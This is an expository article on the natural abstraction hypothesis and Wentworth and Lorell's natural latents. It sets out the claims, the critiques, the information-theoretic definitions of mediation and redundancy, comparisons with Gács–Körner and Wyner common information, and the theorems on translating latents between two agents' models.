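# Natural latents and the natural abstraction hypothesis: the mathematics, the evidence and the scope

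## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows compact high-level summaries, and that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, form their concepts by learning roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend), has developed it since about 2020, recently with David Lorell.

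Temperature is the standard example. A litre of air holds about 10²² molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each one. But the temperature, volume and amount of gas are enough to predict what the gas will do to the walls of its container, or to a thermometer on the far side, because collisions scramble the other details. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes the same point with balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume stay fixed, while chaos destroys all other information about how the balls started out. If this is right, a physicist, an engineer from another civilisation and a neural network that predicts pressure gauges all have reason to arrive at something like temperature. The hypothesis makes the bolder claim that trees, cars and most other everyday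 concepts are like temperature in this respect.

Wentworth also gives examples from engineering and early science. A gear is made of a vast number of rattling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to one number, the gear's angle of rotation. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but in practice about a dozen determine it. Wentworth writes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a short set of slides, that something like this has to hold fairly often for science to work at all.

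In 2021 he split the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

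Wentworth defines "far away" by picturing the world as a web of causes and drawing nested shells around a thing, so that whatever is inside a shell can affect the outside only through that shell. Something is far away if it is many shells out. Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. For example, a system might have an excellent compact summary that no human has ever used. Wentworth regarded the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, though he called the hypothesis as a whole mainly an empirical claim and sketched a plan of experiments to test it.

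### Why minds might agree

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long restatement and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could never predict the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, because noise swamps them almost at once, but it can predict effects of the cat's position and direction. A dog or a robot watching the same cat faces the same noise, so whatever it wants from the cat, it has much the same short list of things worth tracking.

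Wentworth's favourite argument, which he gave in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, starts from the fact that a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures. If the baby began with no idea which sets of pictures might deserve a word, every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would be a possible meaning of "apple". Ruling out all but one by brute force would take roughly 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. So the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts before hearing the word, and natural abstractions would explain what is on the list.

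This argument strongly supports the claim that people share a small set of candidate concepts, but it says little about other minds because all babies have much the same brain. Chan, Lang and Jenner likewise treat agreement among humans as only weak evidence for agreement among minds in general.

Two minds can perform equally well without thinking alike. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described a system that encrypts its inputs, does all its work on what looks like noise, and decrypts its outputs. Such a system could behave optimally even though its internal structure was unrecognisable. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that models with radically different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. Convergence therefore needs some pressure beyond good performance. In 2022 Wentworth guessed that training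 and evolution favour robust solutions, which keep working when the data or the system's own parameters shift a little, and that robust solutions tend to use natural abstractions.

### Two hypotheses and their eight subclaims

Chan, Lang and Jenner divided these claims into two hypotheses that people had tended to conflate. The Universality Hypothesis is that natural abstractions exist, in the sense that many cognitive systems learn similar ones. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is a mathematical proposal that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system. Both rest on a background claim, numbered 0, that the universe allows good abstractions at all, and some version of that claim is uncontroversial.

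The Universality Hypothesis breaks down into four claims.

- 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, relatively small body of information. One observer of a spinning gear may track its angle and another its mass or temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.
- 1b. The abstractions in use form a roughly discrete set. Rotational speed ω and temperature T are natural abstractions of the gear. The mixture ω^α·T^β is not, although by varying the two exponents one could produce an endless smooth range of such mixtures, and claim 1a alone does not exclude a mind that thinks in them.
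- 1c. General-purpose minds can, in principle, all learn the same abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, and acquires one after meeting very little snow. If the claim is true, the concepts of a future AI should not be fundamentally alien to people, apart from those too detailed for a human brain to hold.
- 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. The supporting examples include image-generating networks with internal representations of trees, and human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. The claim runs in one direction only: there may be plenty of natural abstractions that nobody has needed yet.

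Claim 1a is fairly modest. Any mind is much smaller than the universe and has to discard nearly all information about it, so the claim adds only that different minds discard the same information. Claim 1b is stronger than it looks. Without it, a person and an AI could have concepts of "tree" that differ slightly in many ways, and showing the AI a few trees would not settle which concept the person meant. Charlie Steiner, whom Chan, Lang and Jenner cite among earlier critics, has speculated that there may be too many nearly identical natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment.

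The Redundant Information Hypothesis also has four parts.

- 2a. All natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. Anyone can work out the speed of a gear from any small patch of it, given the average velocity of the atoms there and the distance to the axle. The velocity of a single atom, by contrast, is on record nowhere else. Again the converse is no part of the claim, since ω^α·T^β is a function of redundant information too.
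- 2b. There is an exact definition of redundant information, and Wentworth has offered two candidates. In the first, one takes the patches of the gear, picks one at random, redraws its state from whatever the other patches imply, and repeats this many times. The speed of the gear survives, because the remaining patches restore it at each step, while the private jitter of each patch disappears. The second candidate is the smallest unobserved quantity that, once known, makes all the parts independent of one another. Wentworth told the three that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. Natural latents are the current descendant of these definitions.
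- 2c. Most information is not redundant. A water bottle contains more than 10²³ particles, yet about six numbers fix its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. If most information did sit in many places at once, 2a would be nearly empty.
- 2d. Locality, noise and chaos are the reason. Things influence only their neighbours, so information has to cross many layers of matter to get far, and each layer loses some of it. What arrives is what every layer copied almost perfectly.

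Claim 2d is related to Wentworth's telephone theorem, which concerns an endless chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. As the chain goes on, the summary of a late variable needed to predict the first one converges to a fixed limit. Wentworth read this as showing that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out the first full proof, thought that reading went well beyond the theorem, which applies only in the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but from another galaxy it is a low-level detail lost to noise. Most interesting concepts, like the gear's speed, apply at intermediate distances.

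They also found no theorem, as of 2023, that implied any form of the Universality Hypothesis or showed that abstractions are discrete or low-dimensional. They still thought there was substantial evidence for many of the claims from intuition and examples, but they warned readers not to count the theorems as much evidence.

Either hypothesis can be true while the other is false. Suppose that people and neural networks do converge, but only because the networks learn from text and pictures that people made. Universality would then hold across that group, and nothing would follow about redundancy. Numbers are an awkward case for the same reason. Any mind that counts will have the concept of three, yet no single cup on a table carries the information that there are three cups. (One can try to rescue redundancy by taking many different trios as the "parts" of the system, but then the choice of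 parts is doing most of the work.)

The opposite failure is also possible. Every human concept might be a function of redundant information while an AI builds its concepts from different functions of that information, or from redundant information that human senses don't detect. So a finding that two networks represent images alike is evidence about the Universality Hypothesis but has little bearing on the other hypothesis. A theorem about redundancy cannot show on its own that any actual mind uses redundant summaries.

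### The probability and information theory involved

The mathematics of the hypothesis uses half a dozen standard notions, which can all be illustrated with one small example. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, keeps it hidden, and flips it twice.

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. Here two heads has a probability of 0.41, two tails has a probability of 0.41, and each mixed result has a probability of 0.09.

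The identity of the coin is a latent variable, or latent, meaning an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. The two flips, X1 and X2, are the observables. A second modeller could predict the flips just as well by writing down the probabilities of the four outcomes and never mentioning coins, which is a simple case of Quine's problem.

The flips are not independent. After one head the chance of another is 0.82, up from 0.5. But anyone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the second flip from the first. The flips are then conditionally independent given the coin. With Λ for the coin and a vertical bar for "given", this reads

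P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already known has an entropy of 0. Before any flip, the identity of the hidden coin has an entropy of 1 bit. One flip reduces this to about 0.47 bits, written H(Λ | X1) ≈ 0.47, so it is good but not conclusive evidence of which coin was flipped.

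Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X1; X2) = H(X1) − H(X1 | X2). It is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits for the two flips, and zero for somebody who already knows the coin.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how badly one distribution Q stands in for another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they agree. Let Q be the mistaken model in which the flips are independent and all four results have probability 0.25. The divergence between the true distribution and Q is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information, because mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that treats the variables as independent. Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence this way throughout. When a condition such as conditional independence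 holds only approximately, they bound the divergence by a number ε, the approximation error.

### Why alignment researchers care

Chan, Lang and Jenner count four reasons for working on natural abstractions, and they have reservations about most of them.

One is strategy, because alignment gets easier if AI systems learn human concepts by default. In the best case, human values are among the shared concepts, and the job is mostly to point a system at something it already represents. Even if they aren't, an AI would have simple internal counterparts for many human ideas, and researchers could look for them. If the Universality Hypothesis is false, it may be better to work on making AI systems use human concepts in the first place. The three agreed that it matters a great deal whether the hypothesis is true, but they were less convinced that Wentworth's kind of theory is a good way to find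 out.

Abstraction also bears on the foundations of agency, the attempt to say precisely what it is for something to be an agent with values. People value apples and music, and hardly anyone cares about a particular quantum field fluctuation, so an account of values needs an account of the high-level things people value. Wentworth similarly argued on AXRP that physics doesn't define a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so the boundary must come from abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner find this plausible, but they doubt that abstraction has to come first. They note that probability theory rests formally on measure theory, yet one can do a lot of useful probability without it.

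A theory of abstraction might also supply better definitions. Words like "agency", "search" and "modularity" have no agreed technical meaning. If they refer to natural abstractions, the theory would let researchers check a proposed definition, much as a proof lets them check a theorem. The three call this "big if true" but think it unlikely, partly because such concepts look mathematical, whereas the existing work is about physical ones such as trees.

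The last reason is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Wentworth complains that researchers try to extract readable pseudocode from a network without a mathematical account of what its parts correspond to in the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner share the goal but reject the complaint, because one of the field's main activities is already working out what internal activations mean in the real world.

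These reasons depend on different halves of the hypothesis. The strategic case depends on the Universality Hypothesis. The search for better definitions needs only a good mathematical description of abstraction, so it could go on even if AI concepts turned out to be very different from human ones.

Few people work on natural abstractions. The *Natural abstractions* page of the Shallow Review, a survey of research agendas in AI safety, lists Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, and estimates the effort at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents. Looking back on the 2023 critique, one of its writers had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before, and suggested that Wentworth was writing less about them and that other research directions were attracting more excitement.

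### Empirical contact and scope

Two measures are useful for judging a small programme that makes such large claims. The first is empirical contact, the extent to which a theory has yielded measurements on real systems that could have contradicted it. The gear example doesn't count as empirical contact, since nobody would have chosen it as an illustration if the gear had behaved otherwise. A theorem doesn't count either, though it may be useful for designing a test. Training two networks separately on the same physical system and checking whether they arrive at the same summary of it would count.

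The scope of the hypothesis is the range of minds, concepts and uses it is meant to cover. In 2021 Wentworth described the minds as "a wide variety of cognitive architectures". A year later he told the AXRP podcast that the mathematics did not yet address which agents he had in mind. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that by 2023 his working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". The concepts range from the temperature of a gas to, on the most hopeful view, human values. The uses range from identifying what one part of a network represents to aligning an advanced AI.

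## The two conditions that define a natural latent

Claim 2b was that redundant information has an exact definition, and the natural latent is the current attempt at one. Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as a latent that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy, exactly or to within a stated error.

The definition starts from observables X1, …, Xn with a fixed probability distribution. Adding a latent Λ means specifying the probability of each value of Λ given each combination of values of the observables. This leaves the distribution of the observables unchanged. Because any such rule is allowed, latents are easy to construct, and most of them are useless.

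### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent of one another given its value:

P(X1, …, Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · … · P(Xn | Λ).

Whatever the observables have in common then comes through Λ. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that this equation would imply:

D( P(Λ, X1, …, Xn) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X1 | Λ) · … · P(Xn | Λ) ) ≤ ε.

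With two observables, this divergence is I(X1; X2 | Λ), the mutual information that remains between them once Λ is known. In the earlier example of the bag with two biased coins, the identity of the drawn coin mediates between the two flips with zero error. A constant latent explains none of the dependence, so its error is the full 0.32 bits of mutual information between the flips.

A latent is redundant over the observables if each of them alone is enough to work it out:

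Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) = … = fn(Xn).

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a "redund". In the approximate version, one observable may leave a little doubt about Λ:

H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every i.

The entropy H(Λ | Xi) is also a KL divergence. It equals the divergence between the real situation, where both copies of Λ are the same, and one where each copy is drawn separately from the probabilities that Xi implies. Both errors are therefore divergences in bits, so a proof can add them. In the bag of coins example, the coin is a perfect mediator, but it is a poor redund because one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it was.

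Wentworth and Lorell illustrate mediation with a die of unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them. But one roll gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy fails if each roll counts as an observable. They illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle, where the observables are small patches of the picture. Any patch that shows some of the frame is enough to tell the colour, so the colour is redundant. But the patches aren't independent given the colour. If one patch is in shadow, its neighbour probably is too, and a tube that leaves one patch on the right enters the next on the left. The colour therefore doesn't mediate between the patches.

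Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is redundant over any set of observables, because its value is known without looking at them. A latent that copies all the observables always mediates, because knowing it leaves no uncertainty in them that could be correlated. Mediation requires a latent to contain enough information, while redundancy limits how much it can contain. Wentworth and Lorell require both because they prove that the combination guarantees translation between models.

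### A gas, a die and a slow variable

Their main example is an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the detailed states of separate chunks of the gas, each small but containing many molecules. Measuring one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates from different chunks almost certainly agree. Chaos makes the detailed states of the chunks nearly independent given the temperature, provided the chunks are not too close together. Adjacent chunks exchange molecules, so they share details that the temperature doesn't capture. The temperature, or anything that carries the same information, is then an approximate natural latent. If someone might have pumped extra gas into the container, one chunk would also reveal the density of the others, and the latent would have to include the density.

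When each of 1,000 rolls of the die is an observable, the bias mediates exactly, and any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it as all 1,000. But this is only weak redundancy, which means the latent can be recovered from the observables when any one of them is left out. The condition H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε is strong redundancy, which means any single observable is enough, just as one thermometer reading taken anywhere in a well-stirred bath gives its temperature. Weak redundancy covers more cases but gives worse guarantees, because the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove grows with the number of observables.

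Regrouping the rolls avoids this problem. If the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are the other, the bias still mediates, and each observable gives a good estimate of it. With two observables, "all but one" and "any one" mean the same thing, so the bias now approximately satisfies the strong kind of redundancy.

The latent here has to be the bias, not the tally of results, although the two are nearly the same number. Suppose a coin replaces the die and 500 of 1,000 flips land heads. Given that total, the number of heads in the first block fixes the number in the second, so the blocks are strongly dependent. The mediation error of the exact tally is about 5 bits, while that of the true bias is 0. The last few digits of the tally record accidents of the particular flips, which a good summary should leave out.

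The remaining example is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. A person wanders at random through the many rooms of two buildings joined by a seldom-used passage. After a day, their room is almost unrelated to the one they started in, but they are very probably still in the same building. The observables are the starting room and the room a day later. The building is an approximate natural latent because either room reveals it and, given the building, the two rooms are nearly independent. If the buildings are equally likely and there is a 1% chance that the person has crossed over, the later room leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the starting building. The interval has to be long enough for the two rooms to become nearly unrelated within a building, but short enough that the person has probably not changed buildings. The total energy of the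 balls bouncing around a box, in Wentworth's earlier example, is conserved in the same way.

Wentworth and Lorell offer these cases as intuition and compute no errors for them. The omission hardly matters for the gas, because each chunk contains so many molecules, but it matters more than they suggest for the die, as a calculation below shows.

### When an exact natural latent exists

If Λ is exactly redundant over two observables, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint, meaning that some feature of X1 always matches some feature of X2. Mediation then requires X1 and X2 to be independent given that feature. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

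For example, suppose Alice draws a card from a full deck, and Bob draws from a second deck, but only from the cards of the same colour as hers. Each of them can tell the shared colour from their own card, and the two draws are independent given the colour, so the colour is an exact natural latent. If we write Alice's possible cards on the left and Bob's on the right, and draw a line between every pair that could occur together, the diagram has two separate pieces, one red and one black. Anything that both players can work out with certainty must be constant within a piece, because the lines link all of its cards. The colour is therefore the most informative redund, and it is natural only if the draws are independent within each piece. If Bob were somewhat more likely to draw a heart whenever Alice did, the diagram would look the same, but no exact natural latent would exist.

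A small change in the probabilities can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose that 1% of the time Bob draws from his whole deck instead. Every pair of cards is now possible, so the diagram of possible pairs becomes a single piece and only constants are exactly redundant. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, works through the same case with noisy bits and finds that the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. Alice's colour still satisfies the approximate definition, because it mediates exactly and Bob's card leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

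In other cases there isn't even a good approximate natural latent. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let X3 = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the bits determine the third, but any two on their own are independent. Since all four combinations of X1 and X2 occur, f(X1) can always equal g(X2) only if f gives the same answer for 0 and for 1, so only a constant is redundant. A constant doesn't mediate, and its mediation error is 1 bit, because three independent fair bits would have 3 bits of entropy and these have 2. Any latent that does mediate has to determine all three bits. If it left X1 uncertain, X2 XOR X3 would be uncertain too and would always equal X1, so the bits would still depend on one another. But someone who sees only X1 is at least 1 bit short of knowing such a latent.

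Allowing some error doesn't help much. Suppose each redundancy error is at most r. Because X1 and X2 are independent, the amounts of information they each give about Λ add up to at most H(Λ). Each must also give at least H(Λ) − r, so H(Λ) is at most 2r. Λ can therefore account for at most 2r of the missing bit, which leaves a mediation error of at least 1 − 2r. So the redundancy errors and the mediation error can't all be below a third of a bit.

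A relation among these bits links them, and no single bit carries a copy of it. If we treat X1 and X2 together as a single observable, X3 becomes a natural latent between that pair and X3 itself, so whether a natural latent exists depends on how we divide the system into variables.

### Older measures of what two variables share

Information theorists were working on similar questions in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner asked in 1973 how much two people can extract from a pair of variables if each sees only one of them and their answers have to match. In 1975 Aaron Wyner asked instead how much shared randomness two people would need in order to produce such a pair of variables between them. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022), a monograph on both quantities, gives definitions that amount to the following:

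- Gács–Körner common information is the largest H(Λ) for any Λ that is a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone.
- Wyner common information is the smallest I(Λ; X1, X2) for any Λ that makes X1 and X2 independent.

Gács and Körner looked for the largest exact redund, while Wyner looked for the simplest exact mediator. The mutual information I(X1; X2) always lies between their two measures of common information. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), each measure equals the mutual information if and only if the largest redund also mediates. That is the condition for an exact natural latent, so one exists over two variables exactly when all three quantities are equal.

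The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for some simple pairs.

| Pair of observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards of the same colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but 1% of Bob's draws come from the whole deck | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Two flips of the hidden coin | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Two bell-curve (Gaussian) variables with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.58 |

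*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both kinds of common information depend only on the part of each variable that is relevant to the other, so only the colours of the cards matter. The coin attains Wyner's common information for the two flips, because the simplest mediator between two noisy copies of a bit is a hidden fair bit that each copy gets wrong with the same small probability, here 10%. The coin shares 0.74 bits of information with the two flips together, although the flips share only 0.32 bits with each other. The Gaussian row uses the formulas in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019).

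The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, is another near relation. The idea is to compress X1 into Λ while keeping what it reveals about X2, by choosing the rule that minimises

I(Λ; X1) − β · I(Λ; X2),

where β sets how much a bit about X2 is worth. The two observables have different roles, because one compresses X1 and predicts X2, and nobody has to be able to recover Λ from X2. For the two coin flips, a very large β gives back X1 itself. X1 is a perfect mediator between itself and X2, but X2 leaves 0.68 bits of doubt about it, so it is a worse redund than the coin. The bottleneck also has a solution for every pair of variables and every β. A good natural latent may not exist at all.

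Some of the same trade-off carries over. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* argues that, among latents with a given entropy, both errors are smallest when the sum of the I(Λ; Xi) is largest. Entropy then plays roughly the role of β, since a latent with more entropy can mediate better but is harder to recover from a single observable. The redundancy claim follows directly because the redundancy errors add up to n · H(Λ) minus the sum of the I(Λ; Xi). The mediation claim assumes that some function of the observables has exactly the chosen entropy, which can fail when the observables take only a few values. The result is therefore more useful as a guide for computing natural latents than as a general theorem.

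### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

The condition H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε defines a deterministic natural latent, one whose value each observable nearly fixes. A stochastic natural latent has to meet a looser condition. Once someone has seen one observable, the other must tell them almost nothing more about Λ:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε.

Under this condition, Λ may contain randomness that neither observable reveals. For the bag of coins, the deterministic error is 0.47 bits and the stochastic error is 0.21 bits. The difference is the 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the coin that remain after both flips. Adding an unrelated fair coin toss to Λ raises the deterministic errors by 1 bit and doesn't change the stochastic errors.

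The looser condition works better for the bias of a die. A bias is a real number with infinitely many digits, and no finite number of rolls can determine them all, so H(Λ | X1) is infinite. Rounding the bias makes this entropy finite, but coarse rounding leaves the two blocks of rolls correlated through the dropped digits.

A simple identity ties the stochastic errors to mediation. *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, the sequel to the LessWrong essay on common information, derives it from two expansions of mutual information:

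I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(Λ; X2)

I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(Λ; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ) − I(X1; X2).

When one adds these, I(Λ; X2) cancels:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term on the right is the mediation error. The last term is zero for an exact mediator, so the total redundancy error is then at least the gap between Wyner common information and mutual information. That gap is 0.42 bits for the two flips, or 0.21 per flip. Cryptographers already knew this special case, which *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) includes as a known lemma.

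The identity leads to an odd result for Gaussian variables. As the correlation between two of them approaches 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises towards half a bit per observable, and it drops to zero only when the variables are identical. Allowing some mediation error lowers the redundancy error, but when the variables are nearly identical, no latent gets both errors below about 0.2 bits.

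If a biased coin is flipped in two long runs of equal length, the second run halves the variance of the estimate of the bias from the first. This adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The bias is therefore never better than a half-bit approximation to a stochastic natural latent between the two runs. By the same reasoning, the error for a six-sided die, which has five independent probabilities, is about 2.5 bits.

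With all biases equally likely beforehand, 500 flips provide about 3.9 bits of information about the bias. That amount keeps growing with more flips while the error stays at half a bit, so the error becomes relatively less important. But the error bounds are in absolute bits, so collecting more data alone cannot make them arbitrarily small.

In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent exists if and only if a deterministic one does. Whether a good approximate stochastic latent always implies a good approximate deterministic one is unknown. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof and then withdrew it because of a "fatal flaw". They prefer the deterministic version because it makes the theory much cleaner, and they had hoped the proof would let them adopt it without losing generality. One possible approach is to find a function of the observables that has the same mutual information as Λ with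 X1, with X2 and with the pair. Such a function would have the same mediation error as Λ, and its deterministic redundancy errors would be at most twice the stochastic bound ε, but nobody has shown that one always exists. Wentworth and Lorell have offered a $500 bounty for an answer. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* reports a positive answer for Gaussian variables, though without a published proof.

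## The theorem on translation between two models

The translation that mediation and redundancy guarantee is the expression of one model's latent as a function of another's. Wentworth and Lorell set up the problem with two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who hold probabilistic models of the same environment. Alice's model has a latent Λᴬ and Bob's has a latent Λᴮ. The set-up has three assumptions:

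- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
- They divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way.
- Each latent mediates between X1 and X2 in its owner's model.

They may disagree about everything else, including other things they can observe.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob watch a dealer draw the two cards of matching colour described earlier. Alice explains the match by the colour. Bob explains it by the suit of the first card, which mediates just as the colour does. Anyone who knows the suit also knows the colour, because each suit has only one colour. But knowing that the cards are red doesn't tell you whether the first was a heart or a diamond. Alice's concept therefore translates into Bob's, but not the other way round.

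Alice cannot look inside Bob's model. She therefore wants a latent that is a function of Bob's whichever mediator he happens to use.

### A mediator determines every redund

Theorem 1 concerns a mediator Λ and a redund Λ', which may come from different models. If I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε_med, and H(Λ' | X1) and H(Λ' | X2) are both at most ε_red, then

H(Λ' | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the exact case, both errors are zero, so Λ' is a function of Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post with an early version of the theorem, compares the mediator to a pipe between X1 and X2. If the pipe is the only connection between them, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

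The proof takes two steps. Start with someone who knows Λ, and split their uncertainty about Λ' into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ' | Λ) = I(Λ'; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ' | Λ, X1).

Extra knowledge never increases entropy, so the last term is at most H(Λ' | X1), which is at most ε_red.

The other term is the information that Λ' and X1 share once Λ is known. It can only grow if X2 joins Λ', and the chain rule for mutual information then splits it in two:

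I(Λ'; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(Λ'; X1 | Λ, X2).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is at most ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ' | X2), because the information gained about Λ' cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once X2 is known, and H(Λ' | X2) is at most ε_red. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

The same argument covers any number of observables. One can pick two and ignore the rest, because the mediation error of the whole set is at least as large as that of any pair. The argument also works however Λ and Λ' are related, so Alice and Bob need not have built their models separately.

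Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They draw Λ with arrows to X1 and X2, then attach a copy of Λ' to each observable. By their Dangly Bit Lemma, each attachment adds at most ε_red to the error. Deleting X1 and X2 leaves Λ with arrows to two copies of Λ'. As with the redundancy condition, the error of this last diagram is a conditional entropy, H(Λ' | Λ).

If H(Λ' | Λ) is small, some function of Λ equals Λ' with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this is true, but it follows from a standard inequality in information theory. Someone who knows Λ and guesses the most likely value of Λ' is wrong with a probability of at most half of H(Λ' | Λ), measured in bits, so an entropy of 0.1 bits limits the error rate to 5%.

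### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so Theorem 1 applies to it in either role. Let Λ be a natural latent with errors ε_med and ε_red.

- Any other mediator, with mediation error δ, determines Λ to within δ + 2ε_red bits. Λ is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every mediator contains the information in Λ.
- Λ determines any other redund, with redundancy error δ, to within ε_med + 2δ bits. Λ is the largest redund.
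- If Λ' is also a natural latent over the same observables, each of the two determines the other. They are isomorphic: one is a relabelling of the other, up to the errors.

In the card example, the suit of the first card, the first card and the pair of cards are all mediators, and each determines the colour. The only redunds are the colour and constants. Any natural latent for these cards must therefore be the colour, up to relabelling.

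Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties also give minds a reason to converge. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest mediator, because a larger one wastes capacity. A system that has to keep working when one of its inputs fails benefits from information that many inputs repeat. This is an intuition about what optimisation favours, whereas the theorem concerns latents that Alice and Bob already have.

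### Why only natural latents give the guarantee

Theorem 2 adds a converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates between X1 and X2. Then it is a function of every mediator Bob might use as his latent if and only if it is also a redund.

The "if" half is the smallest-mediator property. For the "only if" half, Bob can use X1 itself as his latent. X1 always mediates between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so her latent must be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

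The argument also holds approximately. If Alice can promise that her latent has at most δ bits of entropy given any exact mediator, then her redundancy errors are at most δ, since X1 and X2 are themselves exact mediators. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are at most ε_red, she can promise a bound of 2ε_red. The best bound she can promise is therefore between one and two times her larger redundancy error.

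In the card example, Alice's colour passes this test, but Bob's suit fails because a third spectator who thought only in terms of the second card could not work it out. The converse also implies that no other property, such as simplicity or usefulness, could replace redundancy and give Alice the same guarantee.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example of Theorem 1. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

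The observables are the two batches. The mediator Λ is the bias, and its mediation error is zero. The redund Λ' is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines Λ' exactly, but the second leaves a little uncertainty about it, because a nearly fair coin might land mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this uncertainty as 0.058 bits by summing over all 1001² pairs of head counts.

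They also give a rough check. After 1,000 flips, the estimate of the bias is accurate to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is about 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

Theorem 1 then gives H(Λ' | Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias nearly determines the median. The bound counts the same redundancy error for both X1 and X2, although here one of the two errors is zero. The proof above still works with separate errors, and using them halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value of H(Λ' | Λ), from a normal approximation to the number of heads, is about 0.041 bits, so the simple bound is about three times too high.

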